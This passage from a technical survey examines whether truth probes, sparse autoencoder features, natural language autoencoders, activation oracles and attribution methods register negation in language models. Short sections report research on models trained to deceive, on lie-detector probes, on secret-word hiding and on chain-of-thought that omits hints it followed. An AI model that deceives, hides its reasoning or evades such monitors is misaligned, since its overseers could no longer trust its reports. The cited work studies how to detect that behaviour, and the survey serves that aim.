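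Choosing a layer by its accuracy on affirmative sentences does not avoid the problem. Vicidomini chose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, and the verdicts there were still reversed. Layers are also not comparable across models, and Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negation come mainly from the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements.

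| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The probes worked better on more capable models. In all but the weakest models, the four kinds of probe did about equally well, which also suggests that the choice of probe was not the main problem. As a control, the researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes trained and tested on the same topic then had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original model, so the probes did not create the truth direction.

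However, Bao, Zhang and colleagues set a low bar for success. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, so a probe could pass by ranking a true negated statement above a false one 51% of the time. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found *g* and *q* about equally strong, so small differences between topics could decide whether the probe's verdicts are reversed. A probe on a later layer might have passed on all six topics. Some of the apparent difference between models could therefore come from the choice of layer.

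One of two explanations for an individual failure, proposed by Levinstein and Herrmann, is that the probe found something that only correlates with truth in its training data. Results from early layers support this. A probe on those layers seems to detect whether Paris and France belong together, and adding "not" has little effect on its output. The term "surface correlate" slightly understates this, since the model needs some geographical information to link the two, but that link is not the truth of the sentence.

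Bürger and colleagues favour the other reading, in which the model does represent truth but a single direction fitted to affirmative sentences cannot capture it. On this reading, *g* + *q* accurately describes how true and false affirmative sentences differ, but it is a mistake to assume that true and false negated sentences differ in the same way.

Both readings fit the same geometry, because *tp* can represent either an association between two names or the truth of the claim that "not" denies. The association reading is more convincing in early layers, where *g* is weak, and the truth reading is more convincing around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where both directions are strong. In later layers, one direction may be enough for simple facts. Intervening on negated sentences would help decide between the readings. If changing the activation along *g* changes the model's judgement of the sentence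 but changing it along *q* does not, *q* is probably left over from an earlier step.

An AUROC near 0 does not show that information about truth is missing in either reading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. After Gemma-2-9B learned to deceive rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

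Ally and rival trials correspond here to affirmative and negated sentences. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the second set of probes had about twice as many training examples. The number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Similarly, a probe's excellent results on affirmative sentences are little help in predicting how it will handle negated ones.

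### What does passing the negation test leave open?

Training on negated sentences separates truth from association, but truth may still coincide with another feature in the training data. The earlier calculation applies to any such feature. Suppose *c* is +1 when a true answer follows the user's instructions and −1 when it breaks them, and the activation contains a term $t\,c\,r$. If every training example has *c* = +1, the probe learns *g* + *r*, no matter how many negations the data contains. If *r* is longer than *g*, the probe will then label true answers false and false answers true when *c* is −1.

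von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests of this kind for eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes. Bürger is one of the researchers. In each test, truth goes against a feature that it normally goes with:

- **Following instructions:** The model has to put its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.
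- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes more likely than a true one.
- **A character's beliefs:** The model plays somebody who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including true answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three. This supports the calculation, because the improvement came mainly from the training data rather than from a more complicated probe. The new probe could still be detecting some property other than truth that the three tests don't check for.

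Prompt wording can also matter. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts and their negations, the two kinds of probe had nearly perpendicular directions in some layers. In those layers, the probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the questions. A probe that handles "not" correctly in one format may therefore fail in another.

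It is also unclear how general a truth direction can be. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists, because training on one task may not find it.

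Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, transferred well from one kind to another. They almost completely failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user or when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all of the data did well in every case. The same happens with negation, where training on both affirmative and negated sentences reveals a direction that training on only one kind misses.

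The model may still not rely on a general direction. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but shifting them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. A probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" correctly may thus have found information in the activations that has little influence on what the model writes.

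## Do sparse features and written descriptions of activations register a negation?

Researchers choose in advance what a truth probe should detect, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they have to find out afterwards whether any respond to negation. Nguyen and colleagues searched for such features in translation models. They tested them by changing the activations and checking whether the translation gained or lost a negation.

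### Adding and removing a negation

They began with a contrastive direction, which needs no sparse autoencoder. They ran 150 pairs from their Mini-minus-4 dataset through each model and averaged the difference between the negated and affirmative activations:

$$d = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big(h^{(i)}_{\text{neg}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{pos}}\big)$$

While the model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of this direction, $\alpha d$, to one layer's activation at every token of that sentence. A positive $\alpha$ should add a negation, and a negative $\alpha$ should remove one.

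They then looked for single features with the same effect, in three models for which other researchers had published sparse autoencoders. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on a negated verb than on the same verb in the affirmative sentence. After finding the layers where the top ten features worked well together, they tested the features in those layers one at a time. For each model, they kept one feature that worked well on English sentences and used it for every language.

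The table gives the percentage of translations that flipped when Nguyen and colleagues tried to add or remove a negation, using either the contrastive direction or one feature. The models translated the English sentences into Vietnamese and all the others into English. A translation counted as flipped only if its polarity changed as intended and the rest stayed close to the model's normal translation of the opposite sentence. It also had to be in the right language and free of degenerate repetition. The researchers left out sentences whose polarity the unmodified model got wrong.

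| Model | Source language | Adding, direction | Adding, one feature | Removing, direction | Removing, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | English | 98.0 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Vietnamese | 83.0 | 91.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | French | 92.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Chinese | 99.0 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English | 98.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
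| Qwen3.5-9B | Vietnamese | 97.0 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | French | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Chinese | 99.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | English | 94.9 | 83.8 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Vietnamese | 86.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | French | 87.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Chinese | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 82.3 |

Random directions usually flipped nothing. In Gemma and Qwen, a single feature worked about as well as the full contrastive direction. In Llama, the single feature was weaker, especially in Vietnamese, where it also fires less often.

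The features also worked in four languages that were not used to choose them (Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian), with flip rates of at least 77%. On the longer sentences of FLORES-minus-4, subtracting a feature removed the negation in at least 91.6% of cases. Adding a feature was less reliable in Llama, succeeding in 67.9% of cases for French and 62.9% for Chinese.

### Does the model normally use the feature?

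These flips show that later layers process the added direction as a negation. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the same feature to process an ordinary "not".

One reason is the strength of the push. Since *d* is the average difference between negated and affirmative activations, an α of −1 would on average remove it. Nguyen and colleagues chose among strengths of 2, 4 and 6 and applied them at every word of the source sentence, so they moved the activations well beyond those of ordinary affirmative sentences. For a single feature, they scaled the push to the same length as for the contrastive direction, $|\alpha|\,\lVert d\rVert$, regardless of how strongly the feature itself responds to a negation.

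A gentler test would be to set the feature in a negated sentence to its value in the affirmative version and check whether the "not" disappears from the translation. It might well remain, because other features could carry the same information.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences of the form "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Ann". Some features each responded strongly to one name. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, but the model was still correct on 98% of the prompts when fifteen of them were removed at once.

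The features that responded most selectively to a name tended to have the weakest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. The task involves no negation and the model is very small, but the result is a reason not to choose a negation feature only by its activation difference. Nguyen and colleagues avoided relying on that difference alone by testing the effect of each candidate.

### Which feature deserves the label "negation"?

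Nguyen and colleagues selected one feature in each of three models. The Gemma feature fires strongly on negation markers, such as "not" and its counterparts in the other languages. The Llama feature fires on words in negated contexts, and the Qwen feature fires on both.

A feature that fires on "not" shows that the sentence contains a negation, but not what the negation applies to. A feature that fires on the affected words could also indicate the negation's scope. Mini-minus-4 cannot show whether it does, because each sentence has a single clause and the negation always applies to its verb, so a feature for "words in the scope of a negation" would look much the same as one for "words soon after a negation".

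Sentences from other datasets could separate these possibilities. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", a marker feature should fire on "Not", while a feature for negated meaning should stay inactive on "betrayed". In "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor", the feature for negated meaning should fire on "own" but not on "neighbor". Words such as "unhappy" and "lacks" test the reverse case, because they express a negative meaning without a separate marker. Nguyen and colleagues leave such prefixes and implicit negatives to future work.

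The models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with an English opposite or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling", instead of "not". Subtracting the contrastive direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of these cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want". This shows that the direction affects more than the choice of the English word "not". However, the two Chinese sentences printed in the paper both contain an explicit negation marker, so the result does not show how the models read a sentence without one.

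A label can describe what makes a feature fire or what the feature does to the output. Each of the three features could be called a negation feature based on its effect on translations. "Negation marker" describes what makes Gemma's feature fire, and "negated context" describes what makes Llama's fire. Someone who reads only "negation" might wrongly expect Gemma's or Llama's feature to identify which statement a sentence denies.

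The same ambiguity affects automatic labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model proposes a label based on the texts on which a feature is most active, and the label is scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. This score cannot distinguish a correct label from one that describes something correlated with what the feature represents. On single-clause sentences, the labels "the word *not*" and "a denied statement" give nearly the same predictions, so a fair test of automatic labels for negation has to include sentences on which their predictions differ.

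### Can attribution find the features that an edit changed?

Attribution methods can score features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the features active at the last token, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.

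They then made 100 minimal pairs, some by deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence and others by adding "it was" and a sentiment word to a sentence that had none. They could see which features' activations had changed, so they used AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, to measure whether SHAP gave those features higher scores than randomly chosen ones.

| Edit | GPT-2's output shifted the right way | AUROC of SHAP scores | Correlation with the effect of removing each feature |
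|---|---|---|---|
| Added clause | 70% | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Deleted word | 77% | 0.520 | 0.254 |

SHAP found the features behind an added word fairly well but those behind a deleted word hardly at all. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts.

The definition of the score may also be responsible. For a simple linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its current activation and its average activation:

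$$\phi_i = w_i\,(a_i - \bar a_i)$$

Suppose a feature for praise has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.05, because it is rarely active. When a word of praise raises its activation to 3, the feature scores 5.9. When someone deletes the word and the activation drops to 0, the feature scores −0.1. The deletion changed the feature's activation a lot, but an explanation of the edited sentence would rank the feature near the bottom.

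The two edits also differ in position. The added clause always comes at the end, next to the token where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. Distance from that token could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.792 and 0.520.

None of these edits is a negation, so the figures do not measure how well SHAP would handle "not". Turning "The film was good" into "The film was not good" may switch on a negation feature and switch off a praise feature. If SHAP behaves as it did here, an explanation of the negated sentence would show the negation feature but miss the loss of the praise feature. Subtracting one sentence's scores from the other's would reveal both changes, but for a linear probe this only multiplies each change in activation by a fixed weight, which is why Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided using the original sentence as the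 baseline.

In their study, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method for a probe with a hidden layer correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. All three agreed much less with the measured effects of changing the features, so agreement between explanation methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

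A natural language autoencoder (NLA) could in principle write "the sentence denies that a robin is a bird", which includes the scope of the negation, which a label such as "negation" leaves out. Whether training encourages the NLA to get such details right depends on the reward.

Šekrst and Geld set out how training works. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives the activation at a place in a fixed prompt where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short fragments of text. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the fragments and produces an activation $\hat h$, which should match the original *h*. In the version that Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe, the reward for a description is

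$$r = -2\,\big(1-\cos(h,\hat h)\big)$$

This is 0 for a perfect match, −2 if the two activations are perpendicular, and −4 if they point in opposite directions.

The English is readable mostly because, before this training starts, both copies learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

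The reward depends on one activation and one description, and does not compare the description with a version that says the opposite. A false statement lowers the reward only if it moves $\hat h$ further from *h*, so a missing "not" that leaves $\hat h$ almost unchanged barely lowers it.

Some evidence suggests that this training does little to favour true claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA from implausible descriptions and another from ordinary ones. After training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with their descriptions accounting for 68% and 70% of the variation, respectively. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The second figure may be low partly because the judge was strict.

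### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's descriptions can separate a true account from a false one. The test used a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real conversations. It treated the NLA's own description of each activation as the true account, and gave the reconstructor two kinds of alternative:

- **Accounts of other activations:** The NLA's descriptions of activations from different conversations.
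- **Rivals:** Copies of the true account in which another model had falsified one, two or four claims. In one example, a single word changes from "trademark" to "copyright".

The true description won a comparison if the reconstructor turned it into an activation closer to the real one than the activation it produced from the other description. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with descriptions containing one false claim. The second rate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and its 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8% includes the 50% expected by chance.

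The reconstructor could still use the edited descriptions. Denamganaï used them to pick out the right activation from 40 and succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. A description can therefore contain a false claim and still identify its activation about as reliably as the original does.

A false claim lowers the NLA reward very little because it moves the reconstructor's output nearly at right angles to the existing error. The output was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees, which hardly changed that distance. The table converts the average angles that Denamganaï reports into the NLA reward.

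| Text given to the reconstructor | Angle from the real activation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 22.00° | −0.1456 |
| One false claim | 22.06° | −0.1464 |
| Light paraphrase, all claims still true | 23.78° | −0.1698 |
| Description of another activation | 45.86° | −0.6072 |

At these angles, a true paraphrase lowers the reward about 30 times as much as a false claim does, so the reward depends more on wording than on truth.

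### Were any of the rivals negations?

Denamganaï says that the rivals are contraries, not negations. For example, a conversation could be about neither trademark nor copyright law. Other examples replace "hypertension" with "hypercholesterolemia", and a command that gets data from a website with one that sends data to it.

A rival with the claim "not about trademark law" could be even harder to reject, because it keeps the word "trademark" and may leave the reconstruction closer to the original than "copyright" does. It could also be easier to reject, because the reconstructor contains the early and middle layers of a language model, where Nguyen and colleagues found features that control negation.

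A separate problem is that negated descriptions usually carry little information. Denamganaï measures the informativeness of a claim *c* by the share μ of activations for which it is true:

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

Suppose 1% of activations come from texts about trademarks. Then "about trademarks" carries 6.6 bits of information, and "not about trademarks" carries about 0.01. An NLA gains almost nothing by writing the second kind of claim, so its descriptions may rarely say what a text is not about. This doesn't apply when the text itself contains a negation, because "the sentence denies that robins are birds" is about as specific as "the sentence says that robins are birds".

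To test this directly, a researcher could have the NLA describe the activations of a sentence and its negation, swap the two descriptions, and check whether each description's own activation can still be reconstructed from it. Reading the descriptions would then show whether they differ in polarity or only in an incidental detail that identifies the sentence.

### How far does the 60% result reach?

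The study covers one NLA, one layer and one token position. Many planned comparisons are also missing. A language model confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the rivals with one altered claim, which left 201 of the intended 320.

The assumption that the original description is true is more worrying, because NLAs are known to invent details. If "trademark" was itself invented, it should not be expected to give a better reconstruction than "copyright". If a third of the claims were false before they were altered, and the comparison was right half the time on those, then 60.2% overall would mean about 65% on the rest, which is better but still poor.

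Denamganaï argues that a human reader could not do better than the reconstructor, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the test also uses the real activation. That may be too strong, since a small probe on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from reworded ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the distance measure. The rewordings were still true, so this is not evidence that the probe detects falsehood, but it shows that the distance measure does not capture some of the information in the output.

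All the rivals contained false claims about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. The study did not test claims about a model's plans or intentions, which are harder to check.

Šekrst and Geld report a related earlier measurement by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs. The developers removed single claims about the input from descriptions and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, and removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the developers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims. They also found that the rate of invented claims did not fall during training.

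The developers advise readers not to trust single claims in the descriptions, but to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. This is sensible for many purposes, but it gives little help with negation, because "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" share a theme and differ in a single claim.

### Changing "rewarded" to "penalized"

One of the developers' experiments comes closer to a test of polarity. Šekrst and Geld describe a task in which a model could earn rewards by giving even numbers, and the NLA's description of the model's activation mentioned this. The developers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two to alter the model's activation, which changed its answers.

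"Rewarded" and "penalized" are opposites, not a negation pair, since an answer can be neither, but the result shows that the reconstructor distinguishes the two words. This is compatible with the 60% result because changing a word can move the reconstruction in a meaningful direction while leaving its distance from the original activation almost the same. The change can be strong enough to alter behaviour when researchers add the difference to a model. The reconstruction may therefore contain information about polarity that barely affects the training reward.

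Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence that the description revealed what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld interpret it more cautiously, suggesting that the altered activation works like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalized. The model would respond to that instruction whether or not the original description was accurate.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the expected answer ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the descriptions follow the arithmetic. However, subtracting a word is different from negating it, because a description that leaves out "man" does not state that anyone is *not* a man.

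Their word list includes 29 pairs of opposites, such as "aware" and "unaware". These account for fewer than 3% of the combinations, so the overall success rate is weak evidence of whether an NLA can recover "uncertain" from "certain" by the same method.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A researcher could give it that model's activation from "The city of Paris is not in France" and ask whether the sentence contains a negation, what the sentence denies, or whether the model treats it as true. This is a better way to test for negation than checking whether an NLA's description happens to mention it.

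An oracle's wrong answer would not prove that the information is missing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same word in only 35%. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. These oracles had apparently learned not to report what was present in all their training examples. Negation is much rarer in ordinary text, so it may not cause the same problem, but a researcher should check the oracle's own activations before concluding that a model ignored "not".

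An oracle can also answer correctly without showing how the original model handled the negation. Denamganaï cites Li and colleagues, who found that the outputs of systems of this kind often reflect their own knowledge instead of the other model's. An oracle that recovers the words "Paris is not in France" from an activation can use its own knowledge to classify the statement as false. A better test would use sentences that the original model gets wrong, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" when the model answers "Madrid". A faithful oracle should then reflect how the model handled "not", even where the oracle would have answered correctly.

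The form of the question also matters, because an oracle may tend to answer "yes" to everything. One remedy is to compare its scores for "The sentence is affirmative" and "The sentence is negated". Denamganaï points out that choosing between a claim and its negation requires no threshold for how high a score must be, and describes StateWitness, a system that uses a similar forced choice to detect deception.

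### A model's own reasons

The easiest way to get a written explanation is to ask the model why it gave an answer, or to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Šekrst and Geld review experiments that show why neither can be trusted without checking. When researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or put errors into it, the answer often stayed the same. When they added a misleading hint to the prompt, models followed the hint without mentioning it.

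Both experiments could be adapted to negation by treating "not" as the hint. If inserting "not" changes the answer but the model's stated reasons never mention it, those reasons leave out something that affected the output. If a model writes "the question asks for a city that is not the capital" and then answers "Madrid", its written reasoning mentions the negation but did not determine the answer.

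When a model gives a correct answer with correct reasons, a researcher can test whether the answer depends on those reasons by deleting "not" from the written reasoning, leaving it in the question, and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes back to "Madrid", it must have depended on that word in the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may have read the negation directly from the question, and the stated reason could still correctly describe what it did.

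## What else could produce a pass or a fail, and which controls rule it out?

Suppose adding "not" to a sentence changes a model's answer, and an explanation method gives the word a high score. The score may be right even if the model did not understand the negation, since the model may have learned only that texts with negation words usually get a certain answer. The explanation may also have changed because the sentence has an extra word, or because the method had to run the model on broken sentences.

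### Negation words as a shortcut

Models have learned this kind of shortcut in natural language inference. To build SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It got 67% of the answers right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of a contradiction.

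Negation words account for only a small part of that 67%. None of the five words most closely associated with contradiction occurred in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. In MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied texts, the highest figure was 7.6%.

An attribution method that highlights "not" in such a model is faithful, because the model does use the word. To find out how the model uses it, researchers need sentences for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One control is label-preserving negation, as in the example of the rabbis and the signs. If "not" pushes the model towards "contradiction" as strongly in these pairs as in pairs where the answer should change, the model is probably using the word as a cue.

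Hartmann and colleagues took examples that a multilingual version of BERT had classified correctly and removed negations that didn't affect the correct answer. The model often changed its answer anyway, and in four of the five languages accuracy fell most on contradictions. But the edit could introduce a different cue. In about 29% of the edited examples, only one of the two sentences still contained a negation, and the model tended to classify such pairs as contradictions. Without these examples, the drop in accuracy on contradictions was larger in every language.

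Double negation can expose other shortcuts. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contains sets of six inference problems with up to two negations, and some of the negations don't affect the answer. "The cowboy fell off a horse" does not entail that he fell off a racehorse, but "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does entail that he did not fall off a racehorse. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", the two negations cancel out. The table shows which problems three simple rules would get right.

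| Negations in the problem | Should the answer reverse? | Never reverse | Reverse for any negation | Reverse for exactly one negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Right | Right | Right |
| One, irrelevant | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two, both irrelevant | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Two that cancel out | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| One, relevant | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
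| One relevant, one irrelevant | Yes | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A model that never reverses its answer and one that counts negations both score four out of six, so an overall score cannot distinguish them. Jingyuan She and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on problems with at most one relevant negation. It then scored 100% whenever exactly one negation mattered but only 8.9% when two cancelled out, a failure that ordinary negation pairs would not have revealed.

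Training on *ScoNe* raised every score to 100%, so the test is informative only for models that have not trained on it. For this reason, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) trains its models on SNLI instead.

Opposites test the reverse case, where the meaning changes without a negation word. A model that relies on "not" should miss the contradiction between "The man is awake" and "The man is asleep". But a model can also use opposites as cues. In SNLI, "sleeping" was a sign of contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Hasan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can differ greatly between a negative prefix and "not", even when the meaning is the same. Different explanations for the two wordings could therefore both be faithful.

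### Would any extra word do the same?

A model's prediction may change because a word was inserted, regardless of what the word means. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) checks for this with texts such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." It uses only texts for which the model fills the blank with the earlier verb, here "smoke". Changing "is happy" to "isn't happy" rules that verb out, but changing it to "is very happy" does not. If the model stops predicting "smoke" after both changes, its response to "isn't" is weak evidence that it processed the negation.

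Of the four BERT and RoBERTa models the researchers tested, only the larger RoBERTa did reasonably well on the whole test. The larger BERT passed the basic negation test but failed the controls. When the researchers repeated an earlier test, they found that an ordinary adverb could have a much larger effect than negation. Negating the sentence lowered the larger BERT's repetition rate from 24.6% to 3.3%, but adding "really" to the negated version raised it to 73.6%.

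An explanation method may also favour certain words or positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version of it on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing useful to learn. They recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. An unbiased method would rank each position first about equally often. In the newer model, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Some of these patterns may accurately reflect quirks of the trained models, since the results also varied with the model and the random seed.

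Inserting "not" shifts the later words, so a bias toward certain positions could change the explanation. Running the method on "A robin is also a" controls for this. Only a difference between the effects of "not" and "also" is evidence about negation.

### The masking problem

Many attribution methods remove words and measure how the output changes. Removing "not" from "A robin is not a" leaves "A robin is a", an ordinary start to a sentence. Removing "robin" leaves "A is not a", so the output may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing subject. For example, removing "robin" might lower a logit by 3, with 2 of that due to the broken grammar and 1 to the loss of the word's meaning. If removing "not" lowered the logit by 2 through the loss of its meaning alone, the method would still rank "robin" first, even though losing the meaning of "not" had the larger effect.

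Text unlike a model's training data is called out-of-distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) are concerned about what determines a model's output for such text. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains a classification by replacing the word with a special mask token. That token never occurred in the training data, so the output for it depends largely on the model's random starting weights, but readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned. This concerns the researchers more than the common objection that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. They consider that objection too weak, because removing the word did change the output of the model in question.

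One remedy is to also train the model on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Another remedy is remove-and-retrain, which deletes the highest-ranked words from the data and trains a new model on the rest. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a full training run for every result.

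Retraining can also produce misleading rankings. Cai (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that a problem with the sign of the scores leaves usable information in the data after deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the explanations are. A model retrained without "not" also cannot show how the original model used the word.

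*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that attributions must predict the effects of changing the input in ways the model encountered in training. Deleting "not" is usually such a change, but deleting a noun often is not.

### Replacing words with natural text

A more practical remedy is to replace words with others that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with words meant to change the original model's verdict. If the verdict stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. The fewer words the editor needs to change, the better the attribution method.

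They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, on average 20 to 81% of the film reviews with deleted words were out-of-distribution, depending on the attribution method. So were over 93% of those with mask tokens, but only 1 to 11% of the edited reviews. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, the figure was below 3% for every kind of replacement, so the masking problem is much worse in some models than in others.

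With one editor, a simple gradient method required masking 33.5% of the words to change the fine-tuned model's verdicts. Integrated gradients required 45.7%, slightly more than the 44.6% for random scores. The researchers approximated the integral with only five steps, which may have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage.

An editor is less suitable for testing negation because it can write "not" itself. If an attribution method highlights "very" in "a very good film", the editor can replace it with "not very" or "hardly" and reverse the verdict. The method would then pass the test even if "very" had no effect on the original verdict. A researcher can prevent this by not letting the editor add negations.

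In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) leave the model unchanged and compare two ways of altering the text. They keep the 20% of words with the highest scores and either delete the others or replace them with words from other texts. They do the same with 50 random selections of equal size and calculate how often the highest-scoring words preserve the model's prediction better than a random selection. For Llama 3.2 on inference problems, the words selected by attention scores did better in 86.4% of comparisons with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, so whether the same explanations looked good or bad depended on how the text was altered.

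With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method won less than half the comparisons. Some, such as those at 49.4% and 49.6%, were so close to 50% that they may have been no worse than random. Others were clearly worse, such as gradients in GPT-2 on inference problems, which won 29.5%.

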